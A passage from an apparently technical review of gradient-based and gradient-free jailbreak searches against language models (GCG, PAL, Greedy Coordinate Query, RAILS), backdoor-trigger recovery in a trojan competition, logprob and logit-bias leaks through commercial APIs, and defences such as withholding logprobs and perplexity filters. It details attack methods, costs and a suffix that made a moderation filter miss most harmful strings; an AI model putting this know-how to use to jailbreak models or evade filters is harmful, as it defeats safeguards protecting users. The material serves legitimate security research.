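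### Why the estimate can fail

The loss is a curved function, and a token swap is a long jump on it. If $M$ is an upper limit on the curvature and $\Delta = e_v - e_i$ is the jump, then

$$\mathcal{L}(e_i+\Delta) \le \mathcal{L}(e_i) + \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}\Delta + \frac{M}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 .$$

Doubling the length of a jump doubles the predicted change but quadruples the possible error. Even a jump directly opposite the gradient is certain to lower the loss only if it is shorter than $2\lVert\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}\rVert/M$. The attacker can't shorten the jump, because there are no tokens between the current one and its replacement.

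Suppose each of the origami model's embeddings has only two numbers. The loss starts at 4.9, and a replacement that moves the embedding by $(a, b)$ changes the loss to $4.9 - 2a + a^2 + b^2$. The gradient at the start is $(-2, 0)$, so the estimated change in loss is $-2a$. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the jump and the direction of steepest descent, which is 1 when the two point the same way.

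| Replacement | Jump | Estimated change | True change | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "moon" | (3, 0) | −6.0 | +3.00 | 1.00 |
| "wide" | (2, 1.5) | −4.0 | +2.25 | 0.80 |
| "soft" | (1, 0.2) | −2.0 | −0.96 | 0.98 |

The estimate ranks "moon" first and "soft" last, but the true order is the reverse, and only "soft" lowers the loss. "Moon" moves in the right direction but overshoots the lowest point, at $a = 1$, and ends at a higher loss on the other side. "Wide" also overshoots, and it moves sideways too, where the slope at the start is zero, so the estimate leaves out the increase in loss from that movement.

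GCG can recover from this kind of error because it measures the true loss of every candidate it draws. If "soft" is on the shortlist and GCG draws it, its measured loss will be lower than that of the other two. The estimate harms the search only when it keeps good replacements off the shortlist.

### Correcting the gradient

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, point out that if gradients accurately predicted the effect of swapping a token, GCG could test one candidate per iteration instead of 512. They cut the number of candidates to 20 for Llama-2-7B and then tried to improve the gradient. They tested on the first 100 AdvBench requests and judged the responses with the *HarmBench* classifier. The table also gives the match rate, the share of requests for which the model produced the exact target string.

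| Search | Candidates per iteration | Minutes per suffix | Match rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, default settings | 512 | 85 | 60% | 44% |
| GCG, reduced | 20 | 3 | 54% | 38% |
| Reduced, first correction | 20 | 3 | 72% | 62% |
| Reduced, both corrections | 20 | 3 | 87% | 68% |

Removing 96% of the tests lowered GCG's ASR by only six points on this model, but on Mistral-7B it lowered the ASR from 92% to 74%. The corrections then raised the ASR by far more than the extra tests had, without noticeably increasing the running time.

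The first correction depends on how the model passes information between layers. Each layer has two blocks, and each block adds an adjustment to its input. The gradient passing back through a block therefore has two parts, one from the direct path that carries the input forward unchanged and one from the adjustment. Li, Guo and colleagues found that these parts partly cancelled each other out in most blocks. Halving the adjustment's part raised the match rate from 54% to 72%, while reducing the direct part instead lowered it to zero.

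They also checked which path matters more for real token changes. They changed one suffix token at random, recorded the model's internal values, and inserted them into a run on the original prompt, one path at a time. Values from the direct path changed the loss much more than values from the adjustments. This helps explain why a deliberately distorted gradient guides the search better than the exact one. The exact gradient is correct for infinitesimal steps, but the search replaces whole tokens. However, the main evidence that the distorted gradient predicts the effects of swaps better is indirect, because it comes from the search succeeding more often.

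The second correction replaces the gradient at a single token in a middle layer with the direction in which that token's internal values have moved since the search began. This correction alone raised the match rate to 70%, but applying the same idea to the whole layer lowered the rate to 44%, below that of uncorrected GCG.

Another of their measurements suggests where the linear estimate goes wrong. They changed suffix tokens at random and compared the resulting loss with a linear score computed from the gradient at each layer. The correlation exceeded 0.8 beyond the 14th of the model's 32 layers. The gradient is therefore quite informative about token changes once the first half of the model has processed them, and much of the error probably arises in that half. An attacker would need extra computation to get this accuracy, because every candidate would first have to pass through those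 layers.

### Direction, step size and position

Xu and colleagues focus on a different problem, which is that the estimate mixes direction with distance. It can be written as

$$\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}\Delta = -\lVert\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the jump and the direction of steepest descent. A token can therefore rank highly just because its embedding is far away. In the example, "wide" outranks "soft" despite its poorer alignment. TAO-Attack first keeps the 256 best-aligned tokens at each position. It then draws from these at random, favouring those with a larger predicted improvement.

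On Llama-2-7B, replacing GCG's ranking with this one raised the ASR from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of iterations from 702 to 620. The new ranking seems responsible, because the ASR stayed at 55% when tokens were drawn in the same way but with GCG's ranking. But every success rate in this comparison is a multiple of 5%, so the test may have used as few as 20 requests. The gain would then be only two requests. A new loss that penalises refusals made a bigger difference, raising the ASR from 65% to 100%.

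Ranking by direction doesn't prevent overshooting either. If the search kept the two best-aligned tokens in the example, it would discard "wide" but keep "moon", which is perfectly aligned. At the setting Xu and colleagues use, it would then draw "moon" about 3,000 times as often as "soft". The search therefore still has to check the true loss.

GCG picks positions uniformly at random, even though the gradient also carries information about which positions to change. By the first-order estimate, a high derivative for the current token, $g_{c,i}$, makes every replacement at that position look better. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, followed GCG for 1,000 iterations and found that the best replacements usually came at positions where this derivative was positive. Their attack, MAGIC, changes tokens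 only at such positions, and changes several at once.

MAGIC succeeded on 74% of 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 54% for GCG, and ran up to 1.5 times as fast. (The paper's introduction gives 80% instead of 74%.) The choice of positions may not explain much of this gain. A GCG variant that changes several tokens at once without MAGIC's rule for choosing positions reached 72%, a difference of one request. Hayase and colleagues provide better evidence that position matters in their experiments on exact strings, where they found good positions by testing them rather than from the gradient.

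### Does the gradient have to be accurate?

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* found that GCG worked about as well with a rough approximation of the gradient as with the exact one. The researchers used 16,640 examples of suffixes and their true gradients to fit a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal values at layer 18. With this formula, the attack needs no backward pass, and the rest of GCG stays the same.

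Over 25 iterations on 320 *HarmBench* requests, the ASR on Llama-2-7B was 17.2% with the exact gradient and 19.4% with the predicted one, compared with 49.4% and 50.9% on Qwen2.5-3B, and 5.0% and 4.4% on Qwen3-4B. All three differences are within the margins of error.

The paper measured the accuracy of such predictions only in a related attack, which changes the embeddings directly. The cosine similarity between predicted and exact gradients was between 0.33 and 0.43, and their signs agreed on 59% to 65% of the entries, compared with about 50% for guessing. The match is rough but far from random, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine similarity close to zero. Greater accuracy didn't always make the attack more successful. On one benchmark, the less accurate of two predictors had a success rate of 20.7%, compared with 12.6% for the other.

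These results suggest that GCG only needs a shortlist with some good tokens on it. They don't show that GCG could work without a gradient, because the paper's random baseline tried only one suffix and did no search. A poor approximation of the gradient can also weaken the attack. When Hayase and colleagues used gradients from a larger Vicuna model to attack the smaller one, the success rate on exact strings fell by half. The predicted gradient may have worked better because it came from the target model's own internal values.

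Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared gradient-chosen tokens with random ones at the same positions, though not in a jailbreak. Their attack changed up to 30% of the tokens in each of 300 Wikipedia passages, trying to make the passage as improbable as possible to a model. At each chosen position, the attack shortlisted 50 tokens by gradient, tested them all, and kept the one that raised the loss most. The control put a single random token at every position the attack had changed.

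On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the average loss per token was 3.92 for the original text, 8.52 with random replacements and 11.03 with replacements chosen using the gradient. The gradient-based attack also did more damage than random replacement on the five other models tested. But it had up to 50 tries at each position, while random replacement had one, so the gap of 2.51 between them on GPT-2 reflects both the gradient and the extra tries.

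A further test on GPT-2 helps separate the effect of the gradient's ranking from the effect of testing more tokens. With a shortlist of one token, which relies almost entirely on the ranking, the loss was 8.91, only 0.39 above the random control. Lengthening the shortlist to five tokens added about 0.9, more than twice as much. The top-ranked token was therefore only a little better than a random one, and most of the attack's advantage came from testing more tokens. No control tested 50 random tokens, so we still don't know how much the gradient contributed to the results with longer shortlists.

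The task may also understate the value of gradients for jailbreaks. The random control was already effective because almost any random token makes ordinary text less probable, but random changes to a suffix rarely make a compliant answer more likely.

### No information, weak information or poor use?

The success of gradient-free search could mean three different things about gradients, each of which calls for different evidence.

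The existing evidence suggests that token gradients carry some information about swaps. Hayase and colleagues' search needed about a third fewer queries with gradients than without. Li, Guo and colleagues moved the match rate between 0% and 72% just by changing which part of the gradient they reduced, which couldn't have happened if token rankings didn't matter. To show that gradients carry no information about swaps, an experiment would have to find that GCG performs just as well with random tokens on its shortlists and everything else unchanged. The experiment would need hard targets, since even a useful gradient may make no visible difference on easy ones.

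A more moderate claim is that gradients carry weak information, which an attacker can replace with more tests. If so, random proposals should catch up after a feasible number of extra tests. They do on exact strings, and the near-tie between GCG and plain random search on jailbreaks is also consistent with the claim. But random search made almost no progress on random targets. More tests can therefore replace the gradient on some tasks, but other tasks may require far too many.

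It is also possible that current methods use gradients poorly. A test of this would keep the number of loss measurements fixed and change only how the search uses the gradient. The best evidence is the first correction by Li, Guo and colleagues, which raised the ASR from 38% to 62% with the same 20 candidates per iteration. The results for TAO-Attack's ranking are consistent with this but come from few requests, and MAGIC is weaker evidence because it changed two things at once.

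The gradient may carry little information about the effect of changing a token, and GCG may also use that information poorly. GCG's estimate may be a weak guide partly because GCG uses the raw gradient without correcting it. If so, random search could perform about as well as GCG but still do worse than a method with a better gradient.

Measuring the gradient's accuracy directly would settle more than another comparison of success rates. Researchers could save suffixes from several points in a GCG run, measure the true loss after each of a random sample of replacements, and compare it with the gradient's estimate. They could also count how much more often shortlisted tokens lower the loss than random ones. At about 18 milliseconds per test, as in Zhao and colleagues' timing of GCG, testing 5,000 replacements would take 90 seconds, and testing all 640,000 for one suffix would take about 3.2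 hours. Repeating this on jailbreaks, exact strings and random targets would show whether gradients become more accurate on hard targets or whether useful replacements just become rarer.

### A different clue: the 2024 trojan competition

Gradients are only one way to narrow down the tokens worth trying. In the 2024 competition to find the trigger strings planted in five versions of Llama-2-7B, entrants narrowed down the tokens mostly by using a different clue. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) explain in *Competition Report* that the organisers poisoned a quarter of the training examples so that each model's trigger would switch off its refusals. A separate reward model scored the responses to the entrants' strings, giving lower scores to more harmful responses.

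The winning team, Andriushchenko and colleagues, compared token embeddings between the models, because the trigger tokens appeared so often in training that their embeddings should have shifted unusually far. For each model, they kept only the tokens whose embeddings were among the 1,000 most different in all four comparisons with the other models.

The team searched for five-token triggers. With the full vocabulary of 32,001 tokens, a trigger has 160,000 possible single-token replacements. With the 33 to 62 tokens left for four of the models, it has only about 160 to 310, so random search can quickly try nearly all of them.

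The second row of the score table is the gradient-free version, which the team scored separately after the competition. Scores changed slightly in that re-evaluation. For example, the runner-up's total moved from −29.70 to −29.21.

| Triggers | Model 1 | Model 4 | Other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 3.18 | 6.13 | 12.05 |
| Random search on selected tokens | −6.30 | −4.70 | −19.23 | −30.22 |
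| Winning entry, with some gradients | −6.98 | −7.09 | −19.35 | −33.41 |
| Runner-up | −5.77 | −5.18 | −18.74 | −29.70 |
| Planted by the organisers | −12.02 | −5.18 | −20.53 | −37.73 |

Random search without gradients would still have won, but by only about one point. The runner-up also used the embedding clue and found one of the planted strings exactly. The third-placed team scored −20.45 without the clue. It combined a genetic algorithm with GCG steps and found the GCG steps to be the most productive part of its search. The embedding clue therefore probably helped more than the gradient in this competition, although the entries also differed in other ways.

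The winning entry used gradients on models 1 and 4, which usually refused in nearly the same words. The team computed the gradient for making this refusal less likely and limited random search to the 1,024 tokens it ranked highest. Andriushchenko and colleagues call the entry "slightly better", but it improved the total by about three points, mostly on model 4. On that model, the search found a trigger that worked better than the planted one and shared no tokens with it. The embedding clue would probably not have led to that trigger, since it picks out tokens that the poisoned training had shifted.

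The embedding clue is also less widely available than a gradient. It requires several models that started with the same embeddings but were trained on different poisoned data, a situation Rando and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Both clues require access to the weights, so neither would have helped an attacker who could only query the models.

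## What must an API reveal for the search to work, and does withholding it protect the model?

A gradient-free search needs a number that changes when the suffix gets slightly better. An API supplies that number if it returns log-probabilities (logprobs), but mostly hides it if it returns only text. OpenAI doesn't return logprobs from GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so attackers can't run these searches on it directly. They can still optimise a suffix on another model and try it on Astra. In tests on older models, this approach worked very well against some and not at all against others.

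### What each kind of access reveals

The most revealing APIs return logprobs for prompt tokens as well as generated tokens. An attacker can then put the target string in the prompt and compute the loss over the whole string from one query. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) compared nine APIs in early 2024. Two returned both kinds of logprobs, three returned them only for generated tokens, and four returned none.

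Many APIs also return logprobs for only the few most likely tokens at each position. When "Sure" is not among them, an attacker may be unable to tell whether a suffix made it more or less likely.

| What the API returns | What the attacker learns about a suffix |
|---|---|
| Logprobs for prompt and reply | The loss for the whole target, in one query |
| Logprobs for every possible next token | The loss for one target token per query |
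| Logprobs for the most likely next tokens | The same, but only while the target token is on the list |
| Logprob of the chosen token only | How strongly the model favours its reply, which may be a refusal |
| Text alone | Which reply the model gave |

An attacker who sees only text can sample many replies and count how many begin with "Sure", but this takes far more queries than reading logprobs. Suppose a new suffix raises the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 1.5%. One logprob query per suffix reveals the gain, but with sampling, the attacker would need about 4,000 replies per suffix for a gain of this size to reach two standard errors. A rise from 0.01% to 0.015% would take about 400,000. A run of random search can test 10,000 suffixes, so even at 4,000 replies each, it would take tens of millions of replies for a single request. Attacks that use text alone therefore rely on other scores,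 such as a judge's grade for the whole reply, which may not change from one refusal to the next.

Even if the API returns logprobs, two suffixes are harder to compare when the model reasons before answering. The probability of the answer's first token depends on that reasoning, which can differ from one run to the next.

Other scores can guide a search too. OpenAI's moderation API, which flags harmful text, gave each category a score between 0 and 1, and Hayase and colleagues minimised the sum of these scores. After 2,000 requests, they had a 20-token suffix that made the filter miss 99.2% of 554 harmful strings not used in the search. Without a suffix, it missed about 34% of the full set of strings.

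Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much weaker an attack becomes when it has the loss but not the gradient, using an improved version of GCG on Llama-2-7B. After 1,000 iterations, the attack made the model produce the exact target string for 94% of 50 requests (a table in the paper gives 88%). When they replaced the gradient's shortlist with random tokens, the rate was 78%, a difference of eight requests (or five, by the table). The original GCG reached 56%, so the other improvements mattered more than the gradient did. The most important was starting the target with a space, because Llama-2 is much more likely to begin a reply with a space than without one.

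This comparison isolates the gradient's effect better than most published ones, though the two versions may also have used different loss functions. It suggests that on this model, an attacker with unlimited access to the loss could do most of what an attacker with the weights could. But an attacker using a commercial API has to pay for each query and may see only part of the loss.

### How OpenAI's API changed in 2023 and 2024

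OpenAI's older text-completion API could return logprobs for prompt tokens. OpenAI removed this option around September 2023, according to Hayase and colleagues, and attackers then had to reconstruct the loss one target token at a time. From around December 2023, OpenAI's chat API offered logprobs for generated tokens and for up to five of the most likely alternatives, a limit later raised to 20. This was enough for Andriushchenko and colleagues to run random search on GPT-4 Turbo.

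Users could get around the limit with a separate feature called logit bias. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before the software converts the scores into probabilities. Logit bias lets a user add a constant to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep a chatbot from using a certain word. A large enough constant pushed a hidden token onto the visible list, and the API then reported its altered probability. Since the user knew the constant and could correct for it, an API that showed only five logprobs in effect revealed them all.

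In March 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the returned logprobs. Hayase and colleagues report that in May 2024 an attacker could still infer hidden probabilities by observing how much bias it took to change the model's choice of token, but this required many more queries. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found that each query revealed the scores of four tokens when both features were available. With logit bias but no logprobs, their most precise method took 3.7 queries per token, about 15 times as many.

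Removing logprobs while keeping logit bias therefore makes the hidden scores harder to read, but attackers can still read them. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings could also leak the scores, such as an unrestricted temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

### How the same interface exposed part of the model

Logit bias and logprobs together also allowed Carlini and colleagues to extract part of a model's weights. They made use of the shape of its final layer. For a prompt $p$, the earlier layers produce a list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$, and the final layer turns it into a score for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

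$$z = W\,g(p).$$

The matrix $W$ has $l$ rows and $h$ columns, and $h$ is much smaller than $l$. If $h$ were 2, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, however large the vocabulary. After two suitable prompts, a third would add no independent list. For a real model, the researchers recovered the scores for many random prompts and counted how many of the lists were independent. The count stopped rising at $h$, the width of the model. The scores also revealed $W$, up to an unknown $h \times h$ matrix that mixes its columns.

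The researchers tested this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They found that two small models, ada and babbage, have widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and they extracted ada's final layer for $4 and babbage's for $12. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but didn't publish them at OpenAI's request. They estimated that extracting the final layers of these two models would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

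Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning this one layer. Knowing it doesn't give an attacker the token gradients that GCG uses, because those depend on every layer between the suffix and the output. But OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers reported the problem. OpenAI's March 2024 change, which also made suffix searches more expensive, was therefore probably a response to weight theft rather than to jailbreaks.

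### Two attacks that use a local model to save queries

Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that GCG's 256,000 tests would have cost about $18 per request on GPT-3.5 Turbo at early 2024 prices, not counting the extra queries needed to work out the loss through the API. Their attack, PAL (Proxy-Guided Attack on LLMs), needs fewer queries because an open proxy model does most of the screening.

PAL starts from a suffix already optimised on the proxy, Vicuna-7B. In each iteration, it uses the proxy's gradient to propose 128 modified suffixes and the proxy's loss to pick the best 32. It sends only those to the target model and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the target. PAL can also fine-tune the proxy on the target's replies to make the two models more alike.

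Reading one hidden logprob took two queries, so scoring one candidate in full on an 18-token target would take 36 queries, and scoring 32 candidates would take 1,152 per iteration. At that rate, a budget of 25,000 queries would run out after 21 iterations. PAL therefore drops a candidate as soon as the model's reply departs from the target, provided that another candidate gets further.

Sitawarin and colleagues ran PAL on 50 AdvBench requests and read the responses themselves. The table includes their random search, which has no proxy, and TAP, in which a second language model writes and refines the prompts. The last column shows the average estimated cost of successful runs only.

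| Target model | Attack | Harmful answer | Exact target string | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | PAL | 78% | 28% | $0.24 |
| | PAL, fine-tuned proxy | 84% | 18% | $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | PAL | 70% | 16% | $0.53 |
| | PAL, fine-tuned proxy | 74% | 12% | $0.88 |
| | TAP | 58% | 8% | $1.68 |
| Llama-2-7B | PAL | 48% | 38% | $1.54 |
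| | PAL, fine-tuned proxy | 42% | 36% | $1.93 |
| | Random search | 26% | 10% | $0.60 |

The costs are higher when failed runs are included. A run that used all 25,000 queries cost about $3.60, including $2.15 to run the proxy. On the November version, with a fine-tuned proxy, 26% of runs failed, which raises the cost per success from $0.88 to just over $2. That is still far below the cost of running GCG's full search through the API.

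The proxy seems to have helped on Llama-2, where PAL succeeded on 11 more requests than random search. Part of this gain may have come from the starting suffix, which PAL had prepared on the proxy. Fine-tuning the proxy led to three more successes on one model, two more on another and three fewer on Llama-2, so the benefit of fine-tuning is unclear.

PAL showed that a token search through a commercial API was affordable, but GPT-3.5 was too easy a target to show how much logprobs help against a more resistant model. Andriushchenko and colleagues' hand-written template succeeded on all 50 of their requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo without any search. PAL's scoring also raised its success rates, because one harmful response at any point in a run counted as a success, which gave the model many chances to fail.

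Greedy Coordinate Query, the attack by Hayase and colleagues, had the harder task of making GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a text-completion model, produce an exact harmful string. Its proxy, Mistral 7B, had no safety training, so a suffix that worked on Mistral would have had no refusals to overcome and would have been unlikely to transfer. Mistral could still rank candidate suffixes, because a change that makes a string more likely on one model often does so on another.

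The whole attack cost $80 for 574 strings, or about 14 cents each. It produced 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each, and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. The initial prompt alone produced 161 of the strings. The search produced about 72% of the remaining 413 for at most 10 cents each, and 81% for at most 20.

Both attacks used logit bias in the way that OpenAI blocked in March 2024, so these costs describe an interface that no longer exists.

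### How much noise does a search tolerate?

Hayase and colleagues could ignore the noise in OpenAI's logprobs because its standard deviation was 0.068, while the gap between the best and worst suffixes in their buffer was at least 3. They add that the gap narrowed when the search made little progress.

Andriushchenko and colleagues, by contrast, found that the noise made random search less effective. The two findings are compatible because random search has to detect much smaller gains. At the same noise level, a true gain of 10% would look like a loss about 16% of the time.

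An attacker could lower that error rate to about 0.1% by averaging ten readings of each suffix, which would take ten times as many queries. Adding noise on purpose would therefore mostly raise the attacker's bill, unless the same prompt always received the same noise, because repeating a query would then reveal nothing new. Carlini and colleagues also considered adding noise, to protect the model's weights, and warned that it could make the model less useful.

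Noise also makes the final result less reliable. When Hayase and colleagues retried each of their successful prompts, about 90% produced the target string again. Sitawarin and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models responded more consistently when the most likely token was well ahead of the next one, so for these models they changed the loss to keep improving a target token until it led by a clear margin.

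### Can an attacker manage without the target's logprobs?

Optimising a prompt on a different model seems not to be enough to make the target model produce an exact string. Hayase and colleagues optimised prompts only on one open model and then tried them on another. None of the four pairings they tested produced a single target string, even when both models were versions of Vicuna. When the attack could also measure the loss on the target model, its success rate from Vicuna-13B to Vicuna-7B was 38.8%. Exact strings matter when a model is connected to other software, because the string could be a command to a tool.

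Jailbreaks are easier because many different answers count as a success. Andriushchenko and colleagues had no logprobs from the Claude models in 2024, so they reused a suffix they had optimised on GPT-4. With the template, the suffix had a success rate of 96% to 100% on some Claude 3 and 3.5 models but 0% on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. The template contributed to these results, though on Claude 3 Sonnet nearly all the successes depended on the suffix.

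Anthropic withheld logprobs, but the attackers got the ones they needed from OpenAI's API. Withholding logprobs therefore protects a provider's models only to the extent that no other available model is similar enough to substitute for them. Sitawarin and colleagues expect such substitutes to remain common, because many models share training data and developers often train open models on the outputs of closed ones.

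The 0% results also don't prove that the other two models were safe, since a different suffix or template might have worked. If an API lets the user write the first words of the model's reply (response prefilling), an attacker can supply a compliant opening without any search.

RAILS, the 2026 method that uses neither gradients nor a hand-written template, provides a test of whether suffixes transfer without such a template. Nurlanov and colleagues optimised its suffixes on several open models with different tokenizers. This is difficult for GCG because a token gradient has one entry for each token in a model's vocabulary, and these entries don't correspond across vocabularies. A search that needs only the loss can turn each candidate into text, measure its loss on every model and combine the results.

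The suffixes' success rate was 82.9% on GPT-3.5, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22% on GPT-4 Turbo. These rates, like the paper's other figures, are consistent with 41 requests per model, which would mean 34, 21 and 9 successes. With so few requests, the true rate on GPT-4 Turbo could plausibly be between 12% and 37%.

On GPT-3.5, RAILS did about as well without logprobs as PAL did with them, though the two attacks were tested on different requests and scored by different judges. Withholding logprobs would have done little to protect this model against jailbreaks.

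The case for withholding logprobs is stronger on GPT-4 Turbo. Andriushchenko and colleagues' template succeeded on 28% of requests by itself and on 96% with random search and a good starting suffix. The requests and the judge were the same, so the search and starting suffix together added 68 points. Without logprobs, the researchers would have been limited to the template's 28% plus whatever a borrowed suffix could add. RAILS's 22% suggests that this might not have been much, although RAILS used its suffixes without a template.

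All of these closed models date from before 2025. Transfer to them could succeed or fail completely depending on the target, but we can't infer from these results how often it would work on current models, which have had different safety training and often reason before they answer.

### Which current models return logprobs?

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support logprobs. The model also doesn't accept custom values for temperature or the related setting top_p, which closes another of the routes that Carlini and colleagues had warned about. OpenAI gives no reason for these limits, which may have more to do with how the model reasons than with security.

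The changelog doesn't mention logprobs in its entries for the other GPT-6 models, but developers' tests on earlier models give some indication. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers found that GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, which let users switch reasoning off, returned the logprob of the chosen token. Models in the original GPT-5 series returned an error stating that reasoning models don't support logprobs. Requests for two or more alternatives failed on GPT-5.2 and, at first, on GPT-5.4, though one developer later obtained 20 from GPT-5.4.

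According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, users can switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If OpenAI still ties logprobs to this setting, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna could return them. This is a guess based on how the older models behaved, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it in these documents.

Google officially introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). The feature showed the probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives. Users have since reported losing it on newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user reports that requests to the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews had worked until that day, then returned an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt could get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not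 from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a deliberate decision, which can't be determined from the error message alone.

Anthropic's API offered neither logprobs nor logit bias when Sitawarin and colleagues surveyed it in early 2024, but it may have changed since.

| Models | Logprobs | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | OpenAI's documentation |
| Other GPT-6 models | Not established | OpenAI's documentation doesn't settle it |
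| GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | Yes, with reasoning off and some errors | Developers' tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, although one user reported losing them on 2.5 | Users' reports |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash | No | Users' reports |
| Claude models of early 2024 | No | Researchers' survey |

Only the GPT-6 Astra entry rests on a provider's explicit statement about a current model. Anyone who needs to know whether a particular model exposes its probabilities should test it, because access has changed without clear announcement and can differ between two interfaces to the same model. For example, one developer found that Google's newer Interactions API lacked the logprob settings available in its standard interface (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*).

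### What developers lose without logprobs

Developers mostly want logprobs as a measure of confidence. A program that sorts customer messages into categories can act on a label with a probability of 0.98 and pass one with 0.55 to a person. Google lists classification, autocomplete and checking answers based on retrieved documents among the main uses of logprobs. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, developers ask for another way to score confidence because GPT-5 models don't return logprobs. They could ask the model to state its confidence instead, but the number it writes may not match the probability it gives the label.

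Carlini and colleagues note that logit bias also has legitimate uses, such as forcing a model's output into a required format and imitating the effect of fine-tuning. They suggest that a provider could allow logit bias and logprobs separately but not in the same query, a restriction that made their attack about ten times as expensive. This would preserve most ordinary uses, but it wouldn't stop random search when the target token is already among those whose logprobs the API returns, because the search then doesn't need logit bias.

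Returning only the logprob of the chosen token would be a better compromise for classification. The developer would still see how confident the model was in its label, while an attacker would see the probability of "Sure" only once the model had begun a reply with it. The attacker could still search for suffixes that lower the probability of the refusal's first token, but this is a weaker guide because making one refusal less likely may only make another more likely. A provider could also round the values. A program that passes uncertain labels to a person rarely needs to distinguish 0.91 from 0.92, whereas random search depends on small gains. Neither PAL nor Greedy Coordinate Query was tested against these limits, so how much the limits would slow an attacker is unknown.

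Google has tried limiting the number of requests instead. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user reports reaching a daily limit on requests with logprobs after three calls. A cap that low would stop a search that needs thousands of queries, but it would also make logprobs useless to a developer who classifies thousands of messages a day. A higher cap would help developers more, but attackers could stay under it by dividing their queries among several accounts.

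Sitawarin and colleagues doubt that removing both features is worth the loss to developers, because attacks such as TAP work from text alone. Their objection is convincing for GPT-3.5, where TAP succeeded on 58% to 80% of requests. On Llama-2, however, TAP reached only 4%, compared with 48% for PAL. Logprobs therefore helped attackers most on the model that was hardest to jailbreak by rewording the request, so a provider would gain most by withholding them there.

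Withholding logprobs also makes safety testing harder, because outside researchers can't run a direct search on the model and have to rely on transferred suffixes and rewording. If those attacks fail, the model may be robust, or the attacks may be too weak to find its vulnerabilities. A provider could avoid this problem by giving logprobs only to approved testers.

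## Which defences hold against a search that needs no gradients?

Hiding or distorting a model's gradients doesn't stop random search, which measures the loss after each change and never uses gradients. Withholding logprobs prevents that measurement. Other defences restrict the text an attacker can send, change the model's responses or limit the number of queries.

Work on image classifiers showed the limits of hiding gradients as a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that inputs that fooled the model still existed but the gradient no longer led to them. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

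*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways a defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients. The defence can include a step with no usable derivative, add randomness so that the gradient changes from run to run, or chain so many network evaluations together that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. Rounding every pixel to one of eight brightness levels is an example of the first. The derivative is zero almost everywhere, but a large enough change to a pixel still changes the output, and an attacker can detect this by measuring the output.

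Gradient-free attacks therefore became a test for this problem, also known as gradient masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one as strong evidence of masking, since access to gradients should help an attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) used SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at randomly chosen nearby points. Attacks stronger than those in the original evaluations cut accuracy to near zero for every defence in the paper that lacked adversarial training. On adversarially trained networks, SPSA and a gradient-based attack found similarly damaging changes for almost all images.

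The same test is harder to interpret for language models. Token gradients are a poor guide to whole-token swaps, so random search can match GCG even when no defence is masking the gradient. A clearer sign of masking would be a defence that sharply lowers GCG's success rate but leaves random search's unchanged.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects prompts that contain very improbable text, regardless of how the attacker found it. It catches the random-looking suffixes of GCG and random search more easily than those of BEAST, which samples likely continuations. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a random sample of BEAST's attacks got past a perplexity filter.

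The filter that Boreiko and colleagues used in their fluency test scores each stretch of eight tokens by its seven adjacent pairs. If $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ is the estimated probability of a token given the one before it, the perplexity of the stretch is

$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7},$$

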